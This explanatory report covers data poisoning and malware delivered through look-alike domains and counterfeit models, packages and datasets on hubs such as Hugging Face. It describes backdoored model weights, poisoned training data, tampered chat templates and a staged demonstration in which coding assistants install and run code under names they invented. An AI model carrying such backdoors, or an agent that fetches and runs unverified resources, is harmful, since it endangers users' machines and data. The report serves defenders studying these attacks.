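# Data poisoning through look-alike domains and counterfeit AI services, models and datasets

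## What are look-alike domains, counterfeit AI resources and data poisoning?

A look-alike domain is a web domain chosen so that people or programs will mistake it for another organisation's. The practice is almost as old as the commercial web, and people have usually used it to earn advertising income, steal passwords and spread malicious software. AI development has created new targets, because people who build AI systems rarely make every part themselves. They send requests to a company's model over the internet, install free code libraries, and download models and datasets from model hubs, which are public sites, such as Hugging Face, where users publish their own. An attacker can publish a counterfeit of any of these resources under a name close to the real one. A counterfeit resource is a service, library, model or dataset that falsely presents itself as a known provider's.

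Many counterfeits infect the computer of whoever downloads them. Others could change what an AI system does, for example through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

### How a name comes to belong to someone

A domain name such as example.org stands in for an IP address, the number that locates a computer on the internet. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, describes three parties to a registration in its guide *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). The registrant is the person or company that wants the name. The registrar, one of more than two thousand accredited firms, sells the name and records the registrant's contact details. The registry keeps the master list for one ending, such as .com. If the name is free, the registrar passes the details to the registry, which adds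 the name to its zone file. CENTR, the association of European country-code registries, describes a zone file as a text file linking names to IP addresses and other resources.

From then on the name resolves. A browser sends the name to a lookup server, which asks the registry's servers where to find its records. The registrant controls those records, which contain an IP address, and the browser connects to the computer at that address. The padlock in the address bar does not help much against a look-alike, because a basic security certificate proves only that the connection goes to the name shown, not that the name belongs to the company the visitor has in mind.

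A new name can closely resemble an existing one, as long as it is unused. Some endings have extra conditions, such as residence in a country, and a trademark owner can dispute a registration afterwards, but the first person to pay usually gets the name. The payment usually covers a year and can be renewed. If the registration lapses, a stranger can register the same name and receive the former owner's visitors and links. The namespace is also very crowded and still growing. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* gives a net increase of 33 million names over the preceding year.

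Model hubs and package registries, the public collections from which programmers install code libraries, also give names to whoever claims them first. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account or organisation name, called the namespace, followed by a slash and the model's own name. A new user may pick any namespace that is free. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python libraries, has traditionally had no namespaces, so users claim the package name itself. Each of these services has a single private operator that can remove an account on its own authority, which makes a takedown simpler than it is for a domain. But the usual advice to check the address bar fails on a hub, because the counterfeit is on the hub's genuine domain and only the part of the address after the slash is wrong.

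### The kinds of look-alike name

Typosquatting, strictly speaking, is registering a name that differs from a known one by a likely typing or reading error. Look-alike domains are a wider class, since a name can mislead without containing an error. Attackers have used most kinds against real organisations. *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020, last revised in September 2026) gives several examples. It is an entry in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A criminal group known as FIN7 inserted a letter to make advanced-ip-sccanner[.]com, which led visitors to a malicious program. Another group, TeamPCP, swapped two neighbouring letters in aquasecurtiy[.]org, gave the name of the security firm Checkmarx a different ending in checkmarx[.]zone, and added a word in git-tanstack[.]com. TeamPCP used these three domains to disguise traffic from computers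 it had already broken into, so the names had to fool someone reading a network log rather than lure visitors.

Deleting or substituting a character is just as simple. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (Welch, 2025) gives gogle[.]com as an example of deletion and go0gle[.]com, with a zero, as an example of substitution. The zero resembles the letter o, just as the r and n in rnicrosoft[.]com together resemble an m. Letters from other alphabets can be even harder to spot, since the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical in most typefaces. Domain records hold only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so software converts names containing other letters into a coded form beginning with "xn--". Browsers sometimes show this code instead of the deceptive letters, which reveals the deception.

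We can count the neighbours of a short name using "claude", the name of the AI company Anthropic's models, as an example. Each neighbour differs from it by one error of the four mechanical kinds. A domain label may contain any of 26 letters, 10 digits and the hyphen, but may not begin or end with a hyphen.

| Error | How the count arises | Variants | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | one for each of the 6 letters | 6 | clade, claud |
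| Adjacent swap | one for each of the 5 neighbouring pairs | 5 | calude, claued |
| Substitution | 6 places × 35 other letters or digits, plus a hyphen in the 4 inner places | 214 | clause, ciaude |
| Insertion | 7 gaps × 36 letters or digits, less 6 duplicates, plus a hyphen in the 5 inner gaps | 251 | cllaude, claudel |

The duplicates arise because typing a second "l" before or after the first gives the same word. The total is 476. For any name of n letters without a hyphen or a doubled letter, the total is 74n + 32, so it is 550 for "chatgpt", which has seven letters.

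These figures cover a single ending. Over ten endings, "claude" and its variants make 4,769 names besides the original. Allowing two errors instead of one raises the number much faster, because two of the six characters can be replaced with other letters or digits in 15 × 35², or 18,375, ways. There is no limit to the words that can be added. A company can buy the most likely variants of its name, as MITRE suggests, but it cannot buy them all.

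The count is a poor measure of danger, though. Hardly anyone will type "7laude", but domain names ignore capitals, so "ciaude" can be written as "cIaude", which looks like "claude" in many typefaces. (MITRE's references include a report from 2000 of a scam that replaced the last letter of PayPal with a capital I.) A one-error search would also miss rnicrosoft[.]com, which is two errors away from the original. And many near neighbours are innocent. "Clause" and "clade" are English words and Claudel is a French surname, so each could be the address of an honest business.

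*Squatspotting*, by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, searched the wider web for registered names resembling 721 of the world's most popular domains, using data from September 2024. The paper uses "typosquatting" loosely, to include added words, changed endings and words that sound alike. It found about 2.3 million candidates that resolved to an IP address. About 608,000 of those answered a request for a web page. Of these, 311,000 were parked, showing advertisements or offering the name for sale, and 230,000 belonged to unrelated legitimate services. Only 0.24% of all the candidates, roughly 5,500 names, were plainly malicious.

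The true percentage is probably higher, because that figure depends heavily on Google's Safe Browsing list, which includes only sites already caught, and about three quarters of the names returned no page to inspect. The targets were popular sites in general, not AI providers. Still, not every registered look-alike should be counted as an attack.

### Malware, altered weights and poisoned data

A developer who takes something from a counterfeit source may suffer one of three different harms. News reports tend to call all of them "poisoning", but the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, lists them separately.

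Malware is malicious software that runs on the developer's own machine. It can arrive in an ordinary code library or inside a model, since some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known example is Python's "pickle" format. Opening a pickle file can run any code its maker put there. MITRE points out that a model carrying malware may otherwise work normally, so good answers don't show that the model is safe. Identifying malware requires evidence about the code and what it did on the machine, such as a stolen password or an unexplained connection. The defences are scanning, isolation and file formats that cannot carry code.

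An attacker can take a genuine model, change its weights and publish the result under a familiar-looking name. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The change may add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The file may contain no malicious code for a virus scanner to find. Confirming that a model was altered requires comparing its weights or behaviour with the original's. The main defence is to get the file from the real publisher and check its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

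In data poisoning, an attacker supplies corrupted text, images or labels, and the fault appears only after the victim trains a model on them. MITRE adds that the resulting behaviour may persist when the poisoned data is no longer accessible, so deleting a bad dataset does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Evidence of poisoning has to connect particular training examples with a change in the finished model, ideally by training once with them and once without. Defence has to begin before training, with checks on where the data came from.

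MITRE draws the boundary between the last two harms a little differently. Its entry on poisoned models includes models that an attacker trained on bad data as well as those whose weights the attacker edited directly. For the downloader, the important distinction is who trained the model. If the attacker trained and published it, the model itself is bad, and inspecting the downloader's own datasets will not reveal the problem. A downloader who did the training on the attacker's data may have started from a sound published model.

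One type of attack falls outside all three. Some model files also contain a template that assembles the text sent to the model, including any standing instructions. An attacker can change the template to steer the model's answers without altering the weights or exploiting a flaw in the computer's software, so comparing the weights alone would not reveal the change. MITRE added an entry for this on 31 July 2026.

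### From a registered name to a changed model

For a look-alike name to change what a model does, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone registers the name, whether a domain, an account or a package name.
2. A person or a program reaches it.
3. They take something from it, such as a file, a dataset or a fake service's answers.
4. What they took enters a model's training, or goes into use as part of a working system.
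5. The model's behaviour changes.

Each type of harm depends on a different part of this chain. Malware causes harm at the third link, as soon as the downloaded code runs, and does not require any change to a model. Altered weights skip the victim's training and are used directly. Poisoned data requires every link, including a training run that the attacker does not control and may never hear about.

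Proof that one link in the chain held is only weak evidence that the next one did. Registrations leave public records, so researchers can count them by the million. Visits and downloads are visible mostly to whoever runs the server, and usually only the company training a model knows what enters its training data. If each of the last four links held half the time once the one before it had held, one registration in sixteen would end in a changed model. These proportions are only illustrative, since the true ones are unknown and there is no reason to think they are equal, but they show how a large number of registrations can lead to very few changed models.

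MITRE added registering domains to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, in March 2025. The technique is called "Domains" and is listed under acquiring infrastructure. MITRE grades it "Demonstrated", on a scale that runs from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized". It grades malware in model files and training-data poisoning "Realized", and poisoned models "Demonstrated". The grade for data poisoning covers every route by which bad data can arrive, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used a look-alike domain to poison data.

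The AI-specific danger that MITRE describes in its "Domains" entry involves link-list datasets, which their makers publish as web addresses with labels or captions. Each user downloads the content separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain that is already on such a list and replace the content at its addresses. Nobody has to misread or mistype a name for this to work, because the dataset itself lists the attacker's domain. Look-alike domains are a secondary concern in the entry, which covers them only through its reference to the general ATT&CK catalogue.

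## How do developers and their AI assistants reach look-alike addresses?

A look-alike name does harm only when a person or a program visits it. People reach it by mistyping, or by following a misleading link or advertisement. Since 2025, researchers have also measured a newer route, in which an AI assistant gives its user a made-up address.

### Typing errors and fake AI sites

In November 2026 Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, described 186 domains imitating 27 AI brands, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the coding tool Cursor. The Hacker News' *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures* (2026) lists twelve of them, each a single error away from the brand's name. For example, cluade[.]ai swaps two neighbouring letters, copiot[.]com drops one, chatlgpt[.]com adds one and midj0urney[.]org replaces an o with a zero. Others, such as cloude[.]ai and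 deepceek[.]com, are misspellings that someone who had only heard the name might well type.

The domains led to three kinds of lure. Some visitors saw a fake copy of the internet company Cloudflare's page for checking that a visitor is human. To pass the check, they had to run a malicious command on their own computers. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix, and it needs no flaw in the browser because victims run the command themselves. Other visitors reached a "Security Check" page that delivered Net Guard, a program that takes control of the browser. A third group reached a family of Chrome browser extensions that divert the user's searches.

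Those extensions had 16 listings in Google's official store and 972,000 declared users. The user figure includes everyone who installed the extensions, however they found them, so it doesn't measure how many people mistyped an AI brand. All three lures put malware or unwanted software on the visitor's machine, and none involves a model or a dataset.

The script that screens visitors before the fake Cloudflare page also ran on look-alikes of sites for banks, insurers and business software, and Island counted 211 domains using it. Attackers may have added AI brands simply because so many people now type those names.

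Someone registered cloude[.]ai and cluade[.]ai as early as 13 July 2023, two days after Anthropic opened claude.ai to the public. The date shows how quickly speculators follow a product launch, but not that the two names have been dangerous ever since. Island traced the ClickFix route back to parked domains, which can show different content to different visitors.

### How a parked domain sells its visitors

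A parked domain is a registered name with no website of its own. Its owner points it at a parking company, which fills the page with advertisements and shares the income. Traditionally, the owner earned money only when a visitor clicked an advertisement. In direct search, or zero-click parking, advertisers bid for the visit itself, based on the words in the domain name, the visitor's location and the type of device. The visitor is then sent straight to the winning bidder without clicking anything.

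Infoblox, a network-security company, describes one such domain, a look-alike of a large bank's, in detail in *Parked Domains Become Weapons with Direct Search Advertising* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, gives the name as scotaibank[.]com, which swaps two letters of Scotiabank. When a browser connects, the domain owner's server checks the visitor's IP address. If the address belongs to a cloud provider or a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a user is, the server shows an ordinary page of advertisements. If it looks like a home connection, the server sends the visitor to one of four advertising platforms. The platform examines the browser and device, and may sell the visitor to another network, which can do the same.

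Infoblox scanned the domain more than 1,000 times through home connections and Tor, an anonymity network. It never received the ordinary parking page or anything to do with banking. About 90% of the visits ended at scams, malware or unwanted content. This content always came from a later buyer, never from a direct partner of the major platforms. So even a platform that carefully checks its customers' identities doesn't know who is serving the malware.

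A change at Google may have made the practice more common. In March 2025, to combat fraud, Google began requiring advertisers to opt in before their ads could appear on parked domains. Owners of parked domains lost income immediately, and at least one parking platform advised its clients to switch to direct search.

The screening also misleads defenders. Security scanners usually run from data centres, so they tend to receive the harmless page and report the domain as safe.

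### Links and advertisements that lead to the wrong place

Careful typing doesn't fully protect readers, because the people who build websites sometimes misspell links, and a misspelt link sends everyone who clicks on it to the wrong domain. *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (2024), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, drew attention to research on such links and the "phantom domains" they point to. Security researchers have since applied the term to domains that a language model invents for a real organisation.

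An error in a domain's settings can misdirect even someone who has typed the address correctly. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, runs lookup servers under domaincontrol.com, and someone unconnected to the company owns domaincntrol[.]com, which is missing one letter. Infoblox found more than 19,000 domains whose records pointed to the look-alike. Many of these belonged to the look-alike's owner, but others were clearly mistakes. One site, gambel[.]law, listed both the correct server and the misspelt one, so about half of its lookups could have gone to the wrong place.

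Old links cause a similar problem when a domain expires, even if nobody misspells an address. The University Accounting Service, an American payment company, moved to a new domain in 2022 and let the old one lapse. The owner of domaincntrol[.]com took over the old domain, and people who followed old links to the payment site arrived at malicious content.

Attackers can also buy advertisements to attract visitors. Securitricks' *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes advertisements that led people to fake AI plug-ins carrying Vidar, a program that steals information. It also describes pages written to rank highly in search results. Advertisements work well for attackers because victims never type the address and may not look at it.

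Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews a year of customer incidents that the security company's staff had labelled as AI activity. Sophos confirmed 34 cases, and in nearly all of them attackers had infected users through fake versions of real AI sites and software. The sample is small and includes only companies that pay Sophos to monitor their networks. But it records people getting malware from counterfeit sources, which a count of look-alike domains can't show.

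### What the owners of look-alikes want

Infoblox's finding is alarming compared with a 2014 study, which estimated that parked domains sent visitors to malicious content less than 5% of the time. The actual change may be smaller than the difference between the two percentages. Lloyd, Cheadle and colleagues (2026), in *ICANN Examines Parked Domains and Zero-Click Redirection*, tested a random sample and found some potential for harm in only 5.5% of it. Most of the redirections they saw appeared unlikely to be malicious.

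The two groups probably disagree because they counted different things. Infoblox counted visits, and its detailed results come from look-alikes of famous brands, reached through what seemed to be home connections. Its 90% also includes subscriptions to antivirus software, which may be a nuisance rather than a crime. Parked domains chosen at random need not resemble any well-known name. Mistyping the name of a popular AI service is closer to what Infoblox studied than to what ICANN studied, although neither tested AI brands separately.

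The survey by Wung and colleagues may therefore have undercounted malicious names. It found 311,000 look-alikes showing parked pages but judged only about 5,500 names to be malicious. The researchers visited the sites with an automated version of Chrome, and a server that screens its visitors could easily have shown such a program a harmless page. They also did so in October 2024, before Google changed its policy. If 5.5% of the parked names were harmful to some visitors, the malicious count would rise by about 17,000. At 90%, it would rise by about 280,000. Neither percentage comes from this set of names, so the calculation only shows how much the count depends on what the parked pages do when a real person visits.

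Wung and colleagues concluded that typosquatting is largely a profit-driven business on the edge of legality, rather than a concerted effort by sophisticated attackers. Even the malicious names fit this description, since Google had flagged over 96% of those on its list for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or installing something.

The survey does not rule out that some people register look-alikes to poison training data. The researchers sorted domains by their technical records and the appearance of their pages, and had no category for poisoning. A convincing site offering a counterfeit dataset might have been counted among the unrelated legitimate services, or among the 48% of names that could not be classified because they returned no page.

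Most owners of parked look-alike domains are unlikely to be aiming at poisoning. They earn money from each visit, whatever the visitor does next, while poisoning achieves nothing unless somebody later trains on the data. Parked domains are also badly suited to poisoning because programs that collect web pages for training usually run from data centres, so the screening that fools security scanners would show them an advertising page too. Without further evidence, a newly registered misspelling of an AI company's name is much more likely to be meant to earn money from visitors than to corrupt a model.

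### When an assistant supplies the address

A chatbot can send people to a bad domain without inventing an address. Language models learn from old web pages, which link to domains that have since changed hands. Infoblox cites a case that the Japanese company Kinto Technologies documented in May 2025. A chatbot's answer included an outdated link that led through domaincntrol[.]com to a technical-support scam.

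A model can also produce an address that has never existed. It writes a web address the way it writes a sentence, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If a bank's name often comes before ".com" and business customers often log in at a separate site, the bank's name followed by "business.com" is a plausible continuation. The model can write this address without checking whether anyone has registered it, unless the assistant looks it up.

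Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, reported that researchers at the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. They asked ordinary questions, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark and needed the login page. The answers contained 131 different host names (the full site names in web addresses) on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

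Netcraft counted each domain once, so 34% is the share of domains that were wrong, not the share of answers. If the models gave the correct domain in most answers and a different wrong one each time they failed, a few bad answers would produce a long list of wrong domains. The figure therefore doesn't support Rashid's warning that more than one user in three could go astray. The 28 names also overstate what an attacker could claim, because parked domains already have owners.

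Smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global companies. Rashid attributes this to their names appearing less often in training data. This may be relevant to AI developers, who often use small and recent tools, although Netcraft did not test such tools separately.

An assistant can still link to a fake site when it searches the web. When a user asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the first link was a fake page on Google's free website service. Perplexity had found a real address, but it belonged to a fraudster. Rashid describes a similar danger to programmers from a fake Solana blockchain service that attackers promoted in tutorials and code.

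### Phantom domains

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test. Its paper *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, covers 913 brands in sectors such as technology, finance, health care and government. An automated program collected information about each brand's products and websites. It then wrote questions that a customer, an employee or a developer might ask and filtered out those that were too similar, leaving 685,339 prompts.

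Unit 42 gave the prompts to two inexpensive language models, which it does not name, released in April and June 2025. It ran them at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. Temperature controls how often a model produces something other than its most likely continuation. A model gives each possible next piece of text a score *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of that text is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If one continuation scores one point higher than another, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce it at a temperature of 0.1, about 4 times as likely at 0.7, and about twice as likely at 1.5.

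The models produced about 2.1 million different web addresses. Threat-intelligence systems flagged 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious at the time of the test. About two thirds of the flagged addresses were associated with malware and 16% with phishing, which uses fake pages to steal passwords and other details. The flagged addresses already existed, but another 809,455, or 37%, did not resolve, meaning a lookup found no computer behind them.

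One model invented addresses much more often than the other, with 44.6% of its addresses failing to resolve against 27.5%. Reducing the randomness of the output helped only partly. The share that failed to resolve was 43.1% at the highest temperature, 32.5% in the middle and 34.6% at the lowest. A developer therefore can't eliminate invented addresses by choosing the most predictable setting, because some of them are the model's most probable output.

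Unit 42 uses two measures of how persistently models invent the same domain. "Thermal hallucination persistence" describes how consistently one model produces the domain as the temperature changes. A name that appears only at a temperature of 1.5 may be a chance result that few users will see, whereas one that also appears at 0.1 is likely to recur when users ask similar questions. "Cross-model hallucination consensus" describes whether different models invent the same domain in response to the same prompt. An attacker who registers a name with high consensus could receive visitors from more than one company's assistant. Defenders can use both measures to decide which names to watch.

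These percentages do not describe everyday use, because Unit 42 deliberately wrote prompts that exploit known weaknesses, including models' tendency to accept a false premise. For example, a model asked about the billing portal of a company that has none may invent one.

#### How many phantom domains are there?

Unit 42 reports that the addresses that failed to resolve contain about 250,000 unregistered domains, but this number is hard to reconcile with the accompanying breakdown. In that breakdown, only 10.8% of the failed addresses, about 87,630, have an unregistered domain at their root. In the rest, the model supposedly invented a page or a subdomain, such as "admin" in admin.example.com, on a domain that already existed. Each web address has exactly one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 unregistered domains, and the reported number is nearly three times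 as large.

The breakdown may actually describe the form of the addresses. About half of the failed ones are classed as an invented page on a registered domain. But a lookup uses only the domain and any subdomain, and ignores everything after the slash, so an invented page cannot by itself make a lookup fail. One of the addresses that Unit 42 prints also begins with "sandbox" and ends with a long path, yet its root domain was unregistered when the model produced it. The total could be 250,000 if the other two categories contain many addresses with unregistered root domains, but it cannot exceed 87,630 if the definitions are correct as written. Either number would give attackers plenty of choice, but only the smaller one follows from the published breakdown.

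#### Did attackers register them?

The team monitored the unregistered names and reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models produced them. The article describes six cases, in one of which the order was reversed.

| Organisation imitated | Time from prediction to registration | Use of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Stealing payment and identity details |
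| National postal service | 51 days | Offering a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days | Stealing login details in Bangladesh |
| Competing betting company | 40 days | Same scheme, by the same person or group |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Not described, apart from a re-registration |
| Commercial bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | Stealing login details from company staff |

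Models and criminals came up with the same names in these cases, but that doesn't show that the criminals got them from a model. Several of the names consist of a brand plus an obvious word, such as "login" or "business", and fraudsters were using such combinations long before chatbots existed. In the case from the Emirates, an attacker registered the name on 1 April 2025, nearly a year before the models produced it in the test. Unit 42 treats this as confirmation that people and models arrive at the same names independently, but it is equally good evidence that the attacker did not need a model.

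In the marketplace case, the attacker left behind files showing that an AI coding assistant had helped to build the fake shop. Unit 42 infers from them that the domain name came from the same kind of prediction, but the attacker could have used an assistant to write the code and still chosen the name without one.

A stronger test would compare the watch list with equally plausible names that no model had produced. If attackers registered names from the watch list more often, the models' output would predict registrations better than ordinary guesswork. The article does not include that comparison or the total number of listed names that attackers registered. The six cases clearly show that attackers registered names that models had produced. It is reasonable to expect that assistants also send victims to these addresses, but none of the cases includes a victim who arrived that way. None of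 the six targets was an AI company, and none of the described uses involved a model or training data.

Unit 42 is right that phantom domains are hard for security software to block. Many filters rely on earlier reports of a domain, and a newly registered one has none. AI agents add to the risk because they may fetch an address and act on whatever it returns without anyone looking at it, whereas a person who reaches a fake page still has to enter a password or run a file.

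### Invented package names

Researchers have studied the same weakness in code libraries for longer. When a programmer asks a model for code, the answer often includes an instruction to install a package. If the package does not exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for somebody to follow the instruction. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Package registration is free, so an attacker can try many more names than with domains.

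The standard measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, two of them versions of Anthropic's Claude and the others from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

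In November, Churilov published corrected figures after checking every name twice against the live registries. Invented names now make up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model, about a fifth lower than in the May version. The largest correction concerned packages that programmers install under one name and load under another. For example, a Python program loads the package PyYAML as "yaml", so a correct line of code can look like a reference to a missing package.

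Compared with 2024, the worst results have improved far more than the best. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with openly available weights, invented 4.8% of its package names, far below the earlier average for open-source models. But the best model in the new test invented 3.63%, almost the same as the best model's 3.59% two years before. Churilov tested no smaller open models, which may still do much worse. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

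No comparable series exists for web addresses. Netcraft counted domains in answers to simple questions, while Unit 42 counted addresses in answers to questions designed to cause errors. Their results therefore can't be compared to judge whether models are improving.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, down from 127 in the uncorrected version. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. Of the shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package's name, so a language model's inventions often look like ordinary typing errors. An attacker could not register all 104, because four lie in a namespace that belongs to an existing organisation and the Python Package Index prohibits some names. Domain registries generally have no equivalent list of prohibited names to cover those a model might invent.

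Churilov also checked whether anyone later registered the invented names, which Unit 42's article does not do for its whole watch list. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them.

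Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which gave attackers a ready-made list of targets. They do not seem to have used it. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to reveal a modest effect, and few people may have seen the list, since its archive copy had only 20 downloads. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Unit 42's 250,000 domains, because the number of names attackers could register is a poor guide to how many they will register.

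The models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which is more direct evidence of risk. The registries had already removed those packages.

### When the assistant installs what it has named

In these studies the model only suggested a name, and a person still had to use it. Many coding assistants can now download and run software themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reported on a July 2026 demonstration by researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit. The researchers showed that they could run their own code through popular AI assistants by taking over names that the assistants invent.

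Their tests covered code repositories (shared folders of program files) and "skills" (packaged instructions that extend what an assistant can do). The models invented names in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill. These figures do not contradict Churilov's 3.6–5.0% for packages, because they are the highest rates observed, not averages, and the requests were different. An assistant may be able to name thousands of popular packages but have little information about a new repository and the account that published it.

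The demonstration covers more steps of an attack than the domain studies do, because the assistant produced a name, fetched what the researchers had placed there and ran it. However, the researchers staged the attack themselves, and it gave them control of a computer but didn't change a model's weights or training data. The attack also didn't require a domain, since code repositories usually sit under an account name on a shared site, as models and datasets do on Hugging Face. An attacker can often claim the missing name by opening a free account.

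## What do counterfeit models, libraries and datasets on public hubs contain?

Most of the counterfeit AI resources that security researchers have opened contained malware, and several of the supposed models contained no model. Some of the evidence comes from surveys of names, which cover whole hubs but reveal little about the files. Other evidence comes from investigations of particular repositories, each of which holds the files of a single model or dataset.

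### Look-alike names on Hugging Face

In 2025 a team from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large count of look-alike names on Hugging Face. The researchers compared model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and dataset names with those of the top 100 datasets on the site's trending list. They also looked for organisations whose names imitated those of others.

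| | Names examined | Squatting names found | Share judged suspect | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% | Suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% | Signs of intentional impersonation, in a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% | Explicit malicious intent |

The percentage for models is equivalent to 163 or 164 of the 1,574, or about one in every 6,200 models on the hub at the time. Extending the sample's result to all 625 datasets gives an estimate of about 264. The 4.8% figure for organisations does not match any whole number out of 302, since 14 rounds to 4.6% and 15 to 5.0%. The researchers therefore probably judged a smaller group, and the number of malicious organisations among the 302 is uncertain.

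The three percentages aren't directly comparable, because explicit malice is much harder to establish than a sign of impersonation. The higher figure for datasets doesn't mean that datasets are more dangerous than models, since someone may borrow a famous dataset's name to attract attention or upload an unchanged copy of the original.

Similar names are also normal on a model hub. People who retrain or compress a public model usually keep its name and add a word or a number, so that others know where it came from. *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a detector for confusingly similar names, notes that permissive naming rules help engineers write readable names but also help attackers choose misleading ones. The survey could therefore have overcounted imitations. It could also have undercounted them, because a comparison with the top 100 models would miss imitations of less popular ones.

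### The counterfeit Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. Someone then published a counterfeit with the same model name under a different namespace, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer, the AI-security company that exposed it, calls this typosquatting, although "Open-OSS" looks more like the name of a free-software publisher than a misspelling of "openai".

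The attacker copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model and explains how to use it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the description matched OpenAI's word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a start-up file.

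That file displayed fake training output and then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command led to a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers. On Mac and Linux computers, the attack failed without any visible error. The attacker delivered the program from eth-fastscan[.]org, a look-alike domain that imitated a blockchain analytics service. Victims never had to type or see the domain.

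HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May 2026. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns that look machine-generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. There is no similar breakdown of the downloads, but they averaged nearly four a second, a rate that is hard to explain by human interest in a copy of a free model. It is not known how many people ran the file.

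Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms and removed it. HiddenLayer traced six more repositories, all uploaded on 24 April, to an account called anthfu, which some of the suspicious accounts followed. Their names referred to models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and they contained a nearly identical program that fetched its commands from the same page.

Open-OSS/privacy-filter contained malware but no poisoned data. The case still shows that a counterfeit can reach the most prominent position on a hub, where people browsing for new models will find it without mistyping a name.

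### Models with no model inside

A counterfeit model can also run code without telling the user to start a program. Some models need Python code that the standard loading software lacks, so their publishers supply it alongside the weights. In Hugging Face's software, users allow this code to run by turning on the trust_remote_code option. The publisher's code can then generally do whatever the user's own programs can do. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues examined the use of this option and its equivalents across five model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

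Someone used this option in September and October 2026 to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The most popular one contained no weights, only a script that installed the mining program, and had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later.

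Pluto Security also found evidence that the attack worked. Nine machines, apparently in the same cluster, started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The company estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. Automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, and the malicious code runs only if the user has allowed it.

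Other fakes were equally empty. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes one whose supposed weights were a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a connection letting the attacker control the user's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days. Its address, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, didn't resemble any well-known model's name, so a survey of look-alike names would probably have missed it.

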